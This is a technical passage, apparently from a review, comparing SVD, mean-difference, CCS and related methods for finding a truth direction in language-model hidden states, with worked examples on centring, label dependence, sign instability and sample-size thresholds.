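$D^{\top}D$ is still diag(16, 2, 2), because reversing a row's sign doesn't change the squares or products of its entries. But the mean row is now (0, 0.5, 0.5), so centring leaves the 16 unchanged and reduces only the word part. PCA therefore finds the first axis, which now accounts for 16/18, or 89%, of the squared length.

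Pairs made by appending "Yes" and "No" to a question have mixed signs without any intervention, because either answer may be the correct one. They also need centring, to remove the constant effect of the answer word. Suppose that effect is 3 along the second axis. The rows become

$$(2,4,0),\quad (-2,4,0),\quad (2,3,1),\quad (-2,3,1)$$

The squared sums are now 16 for the first axis and 50 for the second, so the uncentred SVD returns a direction close to the second axis, which separates "Yes" from "No". Subtracting the mean row removes the constant 3 and makes the first axis the leading direction again. Applying the uncentred method for minimal pairs to yes/no pairs would therefore find the direction that separates the answer words. Centring the differences between minimal pairs could remove the truth direction.

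### CRC-TPC and the reading vector

Burns and colleagues named their version contrastive representation clustering by the top principal component, or CRC-TPC. They centre the "Yes" and "No" states separately, then rescale each group by a constant based on the average length of its states, though they consider the rescaling less essential. Next, they take the differences, find the top principal component, and assign each question to one of two clusters by the sign of its difference's projection onto that component. Both groups have a mean of zero after centring, so the differences do too, and PCA's own centring step changes nothing.

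CRC-TPC also differs from the SVD axis in that it projects the difference between the two versions of a question rather than a single statement. This cancels the part the two versions share, which interferes with scoring single statements. But the model has to process every test question twice, once with each answer.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) describe a third version in *Representation Engineering*, a paper on reading and controlling concepts such as honesty, emotion and risk inside language models. They call their procedure linear artificial tomography and the resulting direction a reading vector. To find one for truthfulness, they put a question and an answer into a prompt ending "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is" and record the state at the last token. At that point the model is about to judge the answer's truthfulness, whereas Vicidomini's model has only read a sentence.

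By default, Zou and colleagues pair texts at random, without using labels, rather than building minimal pairs. They typically form between 5 and 128 pairs, subtract one state from the other in each pair, normalise the differences and take the first principal component. If half the texts are true, about half of the pairs will contrast a true text with a false one, in either order, so the mean difference is close to zero and centring does little. However, two random texts also differ in topic, and subtraction does not remove that difference. Zou and colleagues report better results when the texts in a pair are similar in everything but the concept. They also report that a small fraction of runs do much worse, because a random sample happens to contain a superficial feature that ends up in the first component.

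For what the paper calls functions, such as being honest, the pairs do have a fixed order. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, the other tells it to pretend to be a dishonest one, and the same text follows both. If we always subtracted the dishonest state from the honest one, centring would remove the direction the differences share. The paper's formula multiplies the *i*-th difference by $(-1)^i$, which reverses every other row. In the four-row example, this gives the mixed-sign matrix above (or its exact opposite), and PCA finds the right axis.

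That alternating sign matters when interpreting later comparisons. Im and Li compared several ways of finding a steering vector, a vector added to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. They tested seven behaviours, including refusing requests and accepting correction, in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Steering with the mean difference gave the highest accuracy on all seven. For accepting correction, it reached 90%, compared with 68% for PCA of the differences. When they plotted the hidden states for that behaviour, the positive and negative examples separated along a direction almost perpendicular to the PCA vector, which is what the centring trap would produce.

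They attribute the PCA method to Zou and colleagues, but the formula they give takes every difference from negative to positive, whereas the original alternates the sign. If their code followed that formula, they didn't test the original method. They also didn't include an uncentred SVD, and they measured success at steering, not at classifying statements. Their results illustrate well what centring can do to same-sign differences, but they aren't evidence against the SVD axis.

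*EasySteer* provides both possibilities under similar names. Its "Diff PCA" applies PCA directly to positive-minus-negative differences, so it loses the mean difference if the PCA routine subtracts the mean, as most do. Its "Center PCA" measures both states from the midpoint of their pair, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for gender. The mean is then exactly zero, so even a PCA routine that always centres gives the same direction as the uncentred SVD.

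| Method | Rows | Signs of the rows | Effect of subtracting the mean row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVD axis | True state minus false state | All the same | Can delete the truth signal, so the method omits it |
| CRC-TPC | "Yes" state minus "No" state, each group centred first | Depend on the correct answer | None, the mean is already zero |
| Reading vector for a concept | One text minus another chosen at random | Random | Small |
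| Reading vector for a function | One prompt minus its opposite | Alternating | Small |
| Center PCA | Both states minus their midpoint | Each row has a mirror image | None, the mean is already zero |
| Diff PCA | Positive state minus negative state | All the same | Can delete the signal |

### What the variance of a difference rewards

CRC-TPC requires no training, yet it is nearly as accurate as CCS, the trained probe of Burns and colleagues. Decomposing the variance largely explains why.

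CCS turns the hidden states of the "Yes" and "No" versions into two probabilities, $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$, and minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\left(p^{+} + p^{-} - 1\right)^2 + \min\left(p^{+}, p^{-}\right)^2$$

The first part, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one version is true. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second part, the confidence loss, pushes the smaller probability towards zero.

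For CRC-TPC, let $X$ be the score of the "Yes" version along some direction and $Y$ the score of the "No" version. The top principal component is the direction that maximises the variance of $X - Y$, and for any two variables

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)$$

Schouten and Bloem give this in matrix form and credit Belrose and colleagues (2024) with the observation. After centring, the scores in each group average zero, so the first two terms are large when scores lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term is large when $X$ and $Y$ have opposite signs, so that a high score for "Yes" goes with a low score for "No", which corresponds to consistency. Taking the top component of the differences therefore favours much the same properties as CCS, with no loss function to design and no random starting point. The use of pairs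 seems to account for most of what both methods achieve.

The two objectives are not equivalent, though, because high variance can make up for a lack of consistency in PCA. Suppose that along one direction $X$ and $Y$ each have a variance of 1 and are exact opposites. The variance of their difference is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Along another direction, each has a variance of 3 and the two are unrelated, so the variance of their difference is 3 + 3 − 0 = 6. PCA selects the second direction, even though the "Yes" score there doesn't help predict the "No" score. The CCS loss would be lower along the first, because along the second the two versions of a question would often both come out true or both come out false.

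CCS shares this preference. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS probes on LLaMA-2 with one of the two losses removed, using a symmetric form of the confidence loss. On number comparisons, probes with only the confidence loss averaged 100% accuracy and probes with only the consistency loss averaged 66%. On IMDB film reviews, the figures were 81% and 60%, against 87% for the full method. The confidence-only probes for the reviews had an average cosine of over 0.5 with the first principal component of the hidden states. So besides ruling out the answer 0.5, the confidence loss draws the probe towards directions of high variance, which often encode truth in these datasets.

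Schouten and Bloem propose subtracting the first two terms of the decomposition and maximising what remains, $-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)$. In the made-up case, the consistent direction then scores 2 and the unrelated one 0. On the statements about cities, with hidden states read at the full stop, their method classified 99% correctly, while the top component of the differences was at chance.

The decomposition also applies to true-minus-false pairs, with an added term for the gap between average scores. If $X$ and $Y$ are now the scores of the true and false sentences, the uncentred SVD maximises the average of $(X - Y)^2$, which equals $\mathrm{Var}(X - Y)$ plus the squared gap between the two averages. A direction with high variance and no consistent difference between true and false sentences can still come first, but only if its variance exceeds the truth direction's variance plus its squared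 average gap.

### Long differences count for more

Since SVD adds up squares, a difference that is twice as long has four times the influence. In the four-row example, adding a fifth pair with the difference (0, 5, 0) changes $D^{\top}D$ to diag(16, 27, 2). The top singular vector is now the second axis, although the other four pairs have little or no component along it. Scaling every row to length one before the factorisation fixes this. The diagonal becomes 3.2, 1.4 and 0.4, and the first axis is again the top singular vector.

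Vicidomini checked whether long differences determine his axis. He scaled every difference to length one, refitted the axis at the best layer of each of four models, and compared it with the original. The cosine similarity between the two axes was 0.984 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.980 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.974 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.966 for Llama-3.2-3B, which corresponds to angles of about 10 to 15 degrees. Held-out AUC rose on all four models, by at most 0.016. The length of a difference correlated only weakly with the length of the sentence (−0.12 to −0.23).

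This is good evidence that a few long rows don't produce the axis in those four models. He does not report the check for the other ten. The small but uniform gain in AUC also suggests that scaling the rows would be the better default. However, when the model cannot determine a pair's truth value, the difference may be short and mostly noise, and scaling gives that pair as much influence as any other.

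Scaling every row to length one tests only how much individual pairs influence the direction. It does not remove an unwanted component that most pairs share, such as the higher probability of the true word.

### Computational cost

Scoring a state takes one dot product. For Qwen2.5-1.5B that means 1,536 multiplications, compared with roughly 1.5 billion for the model to process the token. Vicidomini says the computation per token is proportional to *d*. He once mentions two dot products per token, but the score along a single axis needs only one. Scoring the state at the full stop is enough to judge a whole sentence.

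Fitting the direction also takes little compute. Since $D$ has 200 rows and 1,536 columns, we can use the 200 × 200 matrix $DD^{\top}$ instead of the 1,536 × 1,536 matrix $D^{\top}D$. Both have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and if $u_1$ is the top eigenvector of $DD^{\top}$, then $v_1 = D^{\top}u_1/\sigma_1$. Computing $DD^{\top}$ takes about 61 million multiplications, a small fraction of what the model needs for one token. Running the model on the training sentences takes nearly all the compute.

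A logistic probe takes practically the same compute to use as the SVD axis, because it also needs just one inner product. It trains on the same hidden states, and fitting it to a few hundred examples is quick. A sparse autoencoder, a trained network that breaks a hidden state down into many separate features, needs more compute. With *m* features, the amount grows with *d* times *m*, but the autoencoder returns a description of the state, while the axis returns a single number. Saving compute is therefore a reason to prefer the SVD axis to heavier methods such as sparse autoencoders, but hardly a reason to prefer it to an ordinary linear probe.

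## What "training-free" and "label-free" mean here

Vicidomini describes the SVD axis as training-free, and as label-free except for its sign. Both terms fit the factorisation itself, but most of the method's steps before and after it require someone to know which statements are true.

### Swapping the labels within a pair

Call the two hidden states of pair $i$ $h_i^A$ and $h_i^B$, in whatever order the sentences happen to come. The pair's row in the difference matrix is

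$$d_i = s_i\,(h_i^A - h_i^B)$$

where $s_i$ is +1 if sentence A is the true one and −1 if sentence B is. The labels affect $D$ only through these signs. Multiplying out gives

$$D^{\top}D = \sum_i d_i d_i^{\top} = \sum_i s_i^2\,(h_i^A - h_i^B)(h_i^A - h_i^B)^{\top}$$

and $s_i^2 = 1$ whichever sentence is true, so the labels drop out. Since $v_1$ is the top eigenvector of $D^{\top}D$, swapping "true" and "false" in any number of pairs leaves it unchanged, except that it may come out as $-v_1$. Someone who scrambled every label would still get the same axis. (This assumes that $\sigma_1$ is larger than $\sigma_2$. If they are equal, the top direction isn't unique, whatever the labels.)

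The mean difference needs a label for every pair, so it lacks this protection. If a random share $q$ of the pairs have swapped labels, the truth component of the average shrinks to about $1 - 2q$ of its original size. That is 80% when one pair in ten is swapped and zero when half are.

SVD doesn't need these labels because it gives a negative weight to any difference that points against $v_1$, which reverses that difference. In effect, it orients the pairs to agree as much as possible, though not necessarily from false to true.

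The result holds only if the mean is not subtracted from the rows. Changing the signs of some rows changes their mean, so centring would make the axis depend on the labels again. Scaling each row to length one doesn't create this dependence, because a vector and its opposite have the same length.

Schouten and Bloem point out that an advantage of label-free probes is that they don't assume the model and the people who wrote the labels agree about what is true. The SVD axis shares this advantage for individual pairs. If a model represents a popular misconception as true, the truth part of that pair points backwards, but it still adds to the same direction in $D^{\top}D$. In the mean difference, it would cancel part of a correct pair's contribution. This doesn't hold for a pair in which both sentences are false, because its row contains no truth part.

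### Where someone still has to know the truth

Writing a minimal pair requires knowing that exactly one of its sentences is true. Vicidomini accepts that no method starting from such pairs can be called unsupervised at this stage. Yes/no pairs require less knowledge, because one of the two answers to a clear-cut question must be right even if nobody knows which. Someone could also write a minimal pair without knowing which sentence is true if, for example, two archives gave different birthplaces for a person and one of them had to be correct. But whoever writes a pair usually knows the answer, and CounterFact lists the correct one in every record. Anyone who uses that dataset already has all the labels and could compute the mean difference from the same hidden states with almost no extra work.

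The pairing also provides a lot of information. *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast*, a commentary on the work of Burns and colleagues, attributes almost all of CCS's performance to the pairs. In the original tests, CRC-TPC averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

Choosing the sign is the next step that needs labels. One labelled pair gives the right sign if the axis ranks that pair correctly. So if the axis ranks 80% of pairs correctly, one random pair gives the right sign 80% of the time, and a majority vote of three does so about 90% of the time. Vicidomini uses all the training pairs. Burns and colleagues did not choose a sign. They reported whichever of the two labellings gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so their reported accuracy could never fall below 50%.

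They also suggested that conjunctions could settle the sign without labels, and Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctive logic to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*. One way to settle the sign is to join a statement from each side of the boundary with "and". One of the two is false, so the combined statement is also false, and the side it falls on must be the false side. This works only if the direction also separates longer, compound sentences.

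*Pairwise Supervision Can Provably Elicit a Decision Boundary* (2020) proves that there is another way to choose the sign without labelled examples if we know which class is more common. Minimal pairs don't meet this condition, because exactly half of their sentences are true.

Vicidomini uses labels to choose the sign of the axis, to evaluate it, and to choose the layer, since he compares layers by AUC, which requires labels. He writes that labels are used only for the first two. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 29 candidate layers, counting the embeddings, and each axis has two possible signs, so the labels select one of 58 candidates. That is much less freedom than a probe with 1,536 weights, but more than the single bit needed to choose a sign. With a fixed depth, no labels would be needed to choose the layer, but the best layer varies between models, from block 10 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B to block 20 of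 32 in the larger Granite model. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default, which needs no labels.

We also need a cut-off score to call a single statement true or false. For minimal pairs, we can use the average of all the scores, which requires no labels. Half the sentences are true, so this average lies exactly midway between the average for true sentences and the average for false ones.

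| Step | SVD axis | Mean difference | CCS and CRC-TPC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing the texts | One sentence of each pair must be true and the other false | Every statement must be known to be true or false | Each question must have two mutually exclusive answers |
| Fitting the direction | No labels | All labels | No labels |
| Choosing the sign | A few labels | Settled by the fit | A few labels, or conjunctions |
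| Choosing the layer | Labels, if chosen by AUC | Labels, if chosen by AUC | No labels, if always the last layer |
| Measuring accuracy or AUC | Labels for the test statements | Labels for the test statements | Labels for the test statements |

"Label-free" therefore describes only the line along which $v_1$ lies, and only once the pairs exist. "Unsupervised" doesn't fit the whole procedure, and Vicidomini avoids the word for the truth axis. "Training-free" is fair if it means that nobody has to fit a classifier step by step. His description, "no optimization of any kind", goes too far, since $v_1$ is by definition the direction that maximises a sum of squares. That problem has an exact solution that needs no starting point or learning rate.

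An exact solution gives the same answer every time. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS from 30 random starting points on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. When they read the hidden states at the answer word, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%. One of their own methods, which solves an eigenvector problem as SVD does, needs no starting point and scored 82%.

Other methods called training-free use labels differently. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TruthV, which tests individual components of the feed-forward networks on 30 labelled questions and keeps those whose activation best identifies the correct answer. The selected components then vote on new questions. TruthV therefore fits no classifier weights, but it needs labels to select the components.

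### Held-out pairs and shuffled labels

The axis can overfit even without training, because $v_1$ can reflect peculiarities of the pairs it is fitted to. Vicidomini therefore runs a five-fold test on the 45 pairs. In each round, he fits the axis and its sign on 36 whole pairs and scores the 18 sentences in the remaining nine.

The best layer reached an AUC of 0.938. None of his 200 runs with randomly swapped labels, each of which repeated the search over layers, reached that value (their best AUCs averaged 0.588, with a 95th percentile of 0.664). His estimate of the p-value is

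$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : A_b \ge A_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1} = \frac{1 + 0}{200 + 1} \approx 0.005$$

where $A_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed AUC, $A_b$ is the best AUC in shuffled run $b$, and $B$ is the number of runs. This is the smallest value that 200 runs can give. A mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA gets the same p-value with an AUC of only 0.638, so the p-value is evidence that there is some signal but doesn't measure how strong it is.

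Shuffling the labels doesn't change the axis at any layer, except possibly its sign. The only other change is to the labels used for scoring. The test therefore measures whether these directions fit the real labels better than they fit shuffled ones. A direction that tracked the probability of the answer word would pass just as easily, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and that probability.

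The 0.938 may also be somewhat too high, because it is unclear how the layer was chosen. The paper describes the layer as chosen on the training folds, but it defines the observed statistic as the highest *held-out* AUC over all layers. Using the held-out scores to choose the layer would inflate the AUC, though the p-value would still be fair because the shuffled runs have the same advantage. Choosing the layer within the four training folds and then scoring the fifth fold only at that layer would avoid the problem.

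### When the sign is unreliable

The sign depends on whether true sentences score higher than false ones on average. For the axis fitted to all 250 CounterFact pairs on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the sign is hardly in doubt. If the scores are roughly normal, an AUC of 0.79 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations between the two averages. With 200 training pairs, that gap is about eleven standard errors.

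The sign is much less certain when each axis covers only one kind of fact. In an earlier version of his work, which used sentences without the final full stop, Vicidomini fitted separate axes to eight relations, such as mother tongue, continent and country of origin. He set each axis's sign from that relation's own pairs and compared the axes by their cosines. Then he drew six new samples of 60 pairs per relation from CounterFact for a Qwen model. The sizes of the cosines barely changed, but in three of the six runs so many signs changed that the new cosines correlated negatively with the original ones (−0.42, −0.26 and −0.21). Reversing two or three axes in each of these runs raised the correlations to between 0.46 and 0.73. A few reversals can have this effect because each one changes the sign of many cosines, and reversing three of the eight axes changes 15 of the 28.

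He found the unstable signs in relations about which the model knew little. To see why this is likely, suppose the differences in some relation have an average projection onto $v_1$ only 0.1 standard deviations above zero. The average of a sample of 60 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.13 standard deviations, so it would be negative about 22% of the time. With eight such relations, at least one sign would be wrong in 86% of samples. If the true average were 0.5 standard deviations above zero, a given sign would be wrong less than once in ten thousand samples.

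A wrong sign has little effect on scoring statements in such a relation, because the AUC is close to 0.5 either way. It matters more when comparing relations, because a negative cosine between their axes would suggest that one relation's axis scores the other's true statements as false.

Vicidomini first tried to align the signs with a single axis fitted to all eight relations together. This failed because the combined axis was almost identical (cosine 0.99) to the axis for continents, which had negative cosines with those for languages. His second solution takes the leading eigenvector of the matrix of cosines and reverses every axis whose entry in it is negative. He chooses the eigenvector's sign so that most axes keep their orientation. This step needs no new labels, and it can't force every set of axes to agree. If three axes have cosines of 0.6, −0.6 and −0.6 with one another, reversing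 one of them makes all three cosines positive. If the cosines are 0.6, 0.6 and −0.6, no reversal can do this, because each one changes the sign of two cosines and so leaves the product of the three negative.

In his final experiments, with 33 relations, the correlation between repeated samples averaged between 0.764 and 0.917 depending on the model, counting only relations with an AUC above 0.6. The comparable figure for the eight relations was 0.53. He says this confirms his diagnosis, but he had also added the full stop and increased the number of relations, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new way of setting signs.

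### Unequal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers

Methods that use yes/no pairs also depend on labels, though less obviously. Centring removes part of the truth signal unless "Yes" and "No" are correct equally often, and balancing a dataset this way, as Burns and colleagues did, requires labels. Angsten and Hays (2023) investigated the effect of unbalanced datasets in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*.

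They took some of the original models and datasets and removed examples with one of the two answers until they reached a chosen ratio. On IMDB film reviews, both the accuracy and the AUC of CCS fell considerably once the ratio reached 20 to 80. On RTE, another dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, they fell considerably once it reached 10 to 90. Some datasets were surprisingly robust. The researchers describe themselves as new to the field and are cautious about how much the problem matters in practice, but they give an example where balance is unlikely. If the question is whether each of many proposed plans would be catastrophic for humanity, the answer should nearly always be "No".

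Centring does more than weaken the signal. If question $i$ has a truth part of size $\alpha_i$, its component along the truth direction after centring is

$$s_i\alpha_i - \overline{s\alpha}$$

where $s_i$ is +1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 if "No" is, and $\overline{s\alpha}$ is the average of $s_i\alpha_i$ over all questions. Suppose "Yes" is correct for 80% of the questions and the $\alpha_i$ average 1 for both answers. Then $\overline{s\alpha} = 0.6$, and any question with the answer "Yes" and an $\alpha_i$ below 0.6 changes sign. Even a probe that found exactly the right direction would get that question wrong. In a made-up example from Angsten and Hays, in which "Yes" is correct for a third of the questions, this reversal reduces accuracy to 66.7%.

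None of this affects the SVD axis fitted to minimal pairs, because every pair contains one true and one false sentence, the method subtracts no average, and flipping the sign of a row doesn't change $D^{\top}D$. An imbalance can still cause errors if we use the axis to classify new statements and set the cut-off at their average score. Suppose true statements score 1 on average and false ones −1. If 90% of the new statements are true, the average score is 0.8, and a cut-off there would classify many true statements as false.

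## The conditions under which the top singular vector is the truth direction

Singular value decomposition finds the direction that the pair differences share most strongly, whatever that direction represents. Four conditions together make the top singular vector $v_1$ the truth direction:

1. The truth part of every pair difference lies along the same direction $t$.
2. The rest of the difference is unrelated to the truth part.
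3. In mean square, the differences are larger along $t$ than along any direction perpendicular to it.
4. There are enough pairs for averages over the sample to be close to averages over all pairs of that kind.

### Where the conditions come from

Let $t$ have length one, and split each pair difference into its projection onto $t$ and a residual perpendicular to it:

$$d_i = \alpha_i t + r_i, \qquad r_i \cdot t = 0$$

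This works for any unit vector, so the split itself assumes nothing. (It does mean that $\alpha_i$ now includes any effect of the changed word that happens to lie along $t$.) Multiplying out and averaging over the $n$ pairs gives

$$\frac{1}{n} D^{\top}D = \overline{\alpha^2}\, t t^{\top} + t m^{\top} + m t^{\top} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i r_i^{\top}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \alpha_i r_i$$

With enough pairs, each average is close to its expected value. If the residual is unrelated to the truth part, in the sense that $E[\alpha r] = 0$, the two middle terms vanish and

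$$\frac{1}{n} D^{\top}D \approx E[\alpha^2]\, t t^{\top} + \Sigma, \qquad \Sigma = E[r r^{\top}]$$

Every residual is perpendicular to $t$, so multiplying this matrix by $t$ gives $E[\alpha^2]\,t$, which makes $t$ an eigenvector with eigenvalue $E[\alpha^2]$. The remaining eigenvectors are perpendicular to $t$ and have the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. Therefore, $v_1$ is $t$ or $-t$ exactly when $E[\alpha^2]$ is larger than the top eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, which is the mean square of the residual along its strongest direction.

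### When different facts have different truth directions

Suppose half the pairs differ along $t_1$ and the other half along $t_2$, by equal amounts and with no residual. If the cosine between $t_1$ and $t_2$ is 0.6, $v_1$ lies midway between them, about 27 degrees from each, which is a tolerable compromise. If the cosine is −0.4, $v_1$ lies midway between $t_1$ and $-t_2$ instead. It then ranks half the pairs correctly and the other half backwards, and reversing its sign only changes which half is correct.

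Vicidomini's separate axes for 33 relations give some idea of how much real facts share a direction. He takes the matrix of cosines between the axes and reports the gap between its two largest eigenvalues as a fraction of the largest. This fraction would be 1 if all 33 axes coincided. It ranges from 0.634 to 0.918 across the 14 models and is 0.817 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The fraction can be high even when the axes are only weakly aligned, since 33 axes with a cosine of just 0.12 between every pair would also give 0.817.

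He also counts the triples of axes whose three pairwise cosines have a negative product, since no choice of signs for the axes can make all three cosines positive. The share of such triples is 19% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30.5% in OLMo-2-1B, compared with the 50% expected if the cosines had random signs. Some of these triples come from relations the model hasn't learned, whose axes are mostly noise. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B has only 1.7%, and its pooled axis also has the highest AUC of the 14 models. A single shared direction is therefore a rough approximation for most of these models, and probably a better one for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B.

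### When the residual goes along with truth

The requirement $E[\alpha r] = 0$ can fail even if $\alpha_i$ and $r_i$ vary independently from pair to pair. Every row of $D$ is a true state minus a false one, so $\alpha_i$ is positive in most pairs, and any residual that doesn't average to zero makes $E[\alpha r]$ non-zero too. In CounterFact, the true answers are more probable than the false ones, which produces a residual of this kind.

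For example, let $\alpha_i = 2$ in every pair, and let the residual lie along one direction $u$, with an average of 0.5 and a mean square of 1. In the plane of $t$ and $u$,

$$\frac{1}{n} D^{\top}D = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the top eigenvector makes an angle of 16.8 degrees with $t$. The mean difference is (2, 0.5), which is 14.0 degrees from $t$. More pairs would not reduce either angle. The mean difference is affected only by the residual's average, while $v_1$ is also drawn towards $u$ by its variation. When $\alpha_i$ is constant, as here, $v_1$ therefore tilts further.

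Im and Li prove that the mean difference is the best single shift, but that shift still includes whatever else changes on average between true and false statements.

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes a form of principal component analysis that multiplies each pair difference by +1 or −1 at random, so that centring doesn't subtract out the mean difference. But the random sign multiplies both $\alpha_i$ and $r_i$, so their product doesn't change, and the method needs the same four conditions as the SVD axis.

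### How far a small violation can turn the axis

Real data will never meet the conditions exactly, so it matters whether a small violation causes a small error. A classical result, the Davis–Kahan theorem, limits how far an eigenvector can turn when its matrix changes. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that is easier to apply. If $A$ is the ideal matrix and $A'$ the actual one, the angle $\theta$ between their top eigenvectors satisfies

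$$\sin\theta \le \frac{2\,\lVert A' - A\rVert}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}$$

The numerator depends on the most that $A' - A$ can stretch a unit vector, and the denominator is the gap between the two largest eigenvalues of $A$. A violation that is small compared with the gap therefore has little effect.

In the example above, the ideal matrix is diag(4, 1), with a gap of 3, and the off-diagonal entries are a change of size 1. The bound on the sine of the angle is 2/3, which allows an angle of up to 42 degrees, but the actual angle is 17 degrees. The classical theorem has no factor of 2 and measures the gap from the top eigenvalue of one matrix to the second eigenvalue of the other. Its bound on the sine is 1/3.30, or 17.6 degrees, which is almost exact, but using it requires eigenvalues of both matrices.

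The version by Yu and colleagues requires the gap of only one of the two matrices, and it can be either, so we can compute the gap from the observed singular values as $(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)/n$. If the gap is 3 and the violation is at most 0.3, $v_1$ is within 12 degrees of the truth direction. The limit of 0.3 has to be assumed, because we can't determine the size of the violation from the data.

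The factor of 2 can't be improved in general. If the eigenvalues are 3 and 1, lowering the first to just under 2 and raising the second to 2 makes the new top eigenvector perpendicular to the old one, even though the change is only about half the gap.

### When another direction is stronger

This swap happens when some residual direction has a larger mean square than truth. With unlimited pairs and $E[\alpha^2] = 4$, $v_1$ is $t$ if the strongest residual direction has a mean square of 3.9. At 4.1, $v_1$ is perpendicular to $t$, and $t$ becomes the second singular vector. Between those two values, the gap is too small for the bound to rule out a swap.

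The top singular vector $v_1$ can be the truth direction $t$ even when the total residual is much larger than the component along $t$. Suppose the mean square is 4 along $t$ and 1 along each of the other 1,535 directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The component along $t$ then makes up only 0.26% of the squared length of a typical difference, but no other single direction has as large a mean square, so $v_1$ is still $t$ with unlimited pairs.

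The truth direction is often among the leading principal components without being the first. Schouten and Bloem tested the first five components of the pair differences on nine datasets. The first component was the most accurate on seven datasets at the answer word (tied on one), but on only four at the full stop. On Amazon reviews at the full stop, the first component classified 53% correctly and the second 92%.

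Vicidomini tested whether the second singular vector, $v_2$, was the truth direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B by fitting a logistic regression to the scores along $v_1$ and $v_2$. On CounterFact, adding $v_2$ raised the held-out AUC only from 0.792 to 0.795, and on his 45 pairs the AUC fell from 0.938 to 0.931. This is good evidence that $v_2$ was not the truth direction, since adding the truth direction should have helped a great deal. His conclusion that the decomposition puts the entire signal in $v_1$ goes too far, because a probe using all 1,536 dimensions reached 0.854 on CounterFact.

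The mean difference can recover the truth direction even when truth isn't the strongest direction, because averaging over enough pairs removes even a large residual if its mean is zero. This is the main theoretical advantage of using the labels.

### How many pairs it takes

With few pairs, chance similarities among the residuals can look like a shared direction. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) derives how well SVD recovers a direction hidden in random noise when the matrix is large, with an explicit formula for Gaussian noise.

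To apply it here, assume that $\alpha_i = \alpha$ in every pair and that the rest of each difference is independent noise with variance $\tau^2$ in every dimension. Write $\ell = \alpha^2/\tau^2$ for the strength of truth relative to the noise in one dimension, and $\gamma = d/n$ for the number of dimensions per pair. After rescaling, their threshold becomes

$$\ell > \sqrt{d/n}$$

Below it, the cosine between $v_1$ and $t$ tends to zero, so the axis contains no usable information about truth. Above it,

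$$\cos^2(v_1, t) \approx \frac{1 - \gamma/\ell^2}{1 + \gamma/\ell}$$

The corresponding formula for the mean difference takes one line to derive. Averaging leaves the truth part at $\alpha t$ and reduces the noise to a squared length of about $d\tau^2/n$, so

$$\cos^2(\bar d, t) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2 + d\tau^2/n} = \frac{1}{1 + \gamma/\ell}$$

This has no threshold. The mean difference gets steadily worse as the signal weakens, while $v_1$ loses it altogether.

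With $d = 1{,}536$, the threshold for $\ell$ is 5.8 at 45 pairs and 2.5 at 250. The formulas give these cosines with the truth direction:

| Strength of truth, $\ell$ | $v_1$, 45 pairs | Mean difference, 45 pairs | $v_1$, 250 pairs | Mean difference, 250 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

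These numbers are calculated from an idealised model, not measured in any network, and $\ell = 20$ is an illustrative value. At that value, truth would make up about 1.3% of the squared length of a typical difference, which isn't an especially strong signal. Even so, the labels add almost nothing once there are 250 pairs (0.868 for $v_1$ and 0.875 for the mean difference). They matter much more when the signal is near the threshold.

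The formulas also suggest why Vicidomini's axes for single relations are so unstable when the model knows little. He fits each axis to 60 pairs, so in OLMo-2-1B, which has 2,048 dimensions, the threshold is 5.8. A relation below it would produce a nearly random axis in every sample.

### When the model separates only some of the facts

The mean difference outperforms SVD in the table because every pair has the same $\alpha$. If the model separates some pairs strongly and others not at all, SVD can do better, because it gives more weight to pairs with a large projection onto $v_1$.

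Suppose that only 32% of the pairs contain any truth part, which is the know-rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and that $\ell = 20$ for those pairs. The average of $\alpha_i$ falls to 32% of its previous value, so its square falls to about 10%. The mean square, which matters for SVD, falls only to 32%. With 250 pairs, the cosine with $t$ is then 0.66 for $v_1$ and 0.50 for the mean difference. With 45 pairs, $v_1$ is so close to its threshold that the mean difference is better again, at 0.24 against 0.16. (Real facts won't divide this neatly, since a model may partly distinguish a pair that it fails to complete.)

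Adding pairs that the model can't tell apart can make $v_1$ less aligned with the truth direction. With 60 pairs at $\ell = 20$, the cosine between the two is 0.64. Adding 828 pairs with no truth part lowers it to 0.15.

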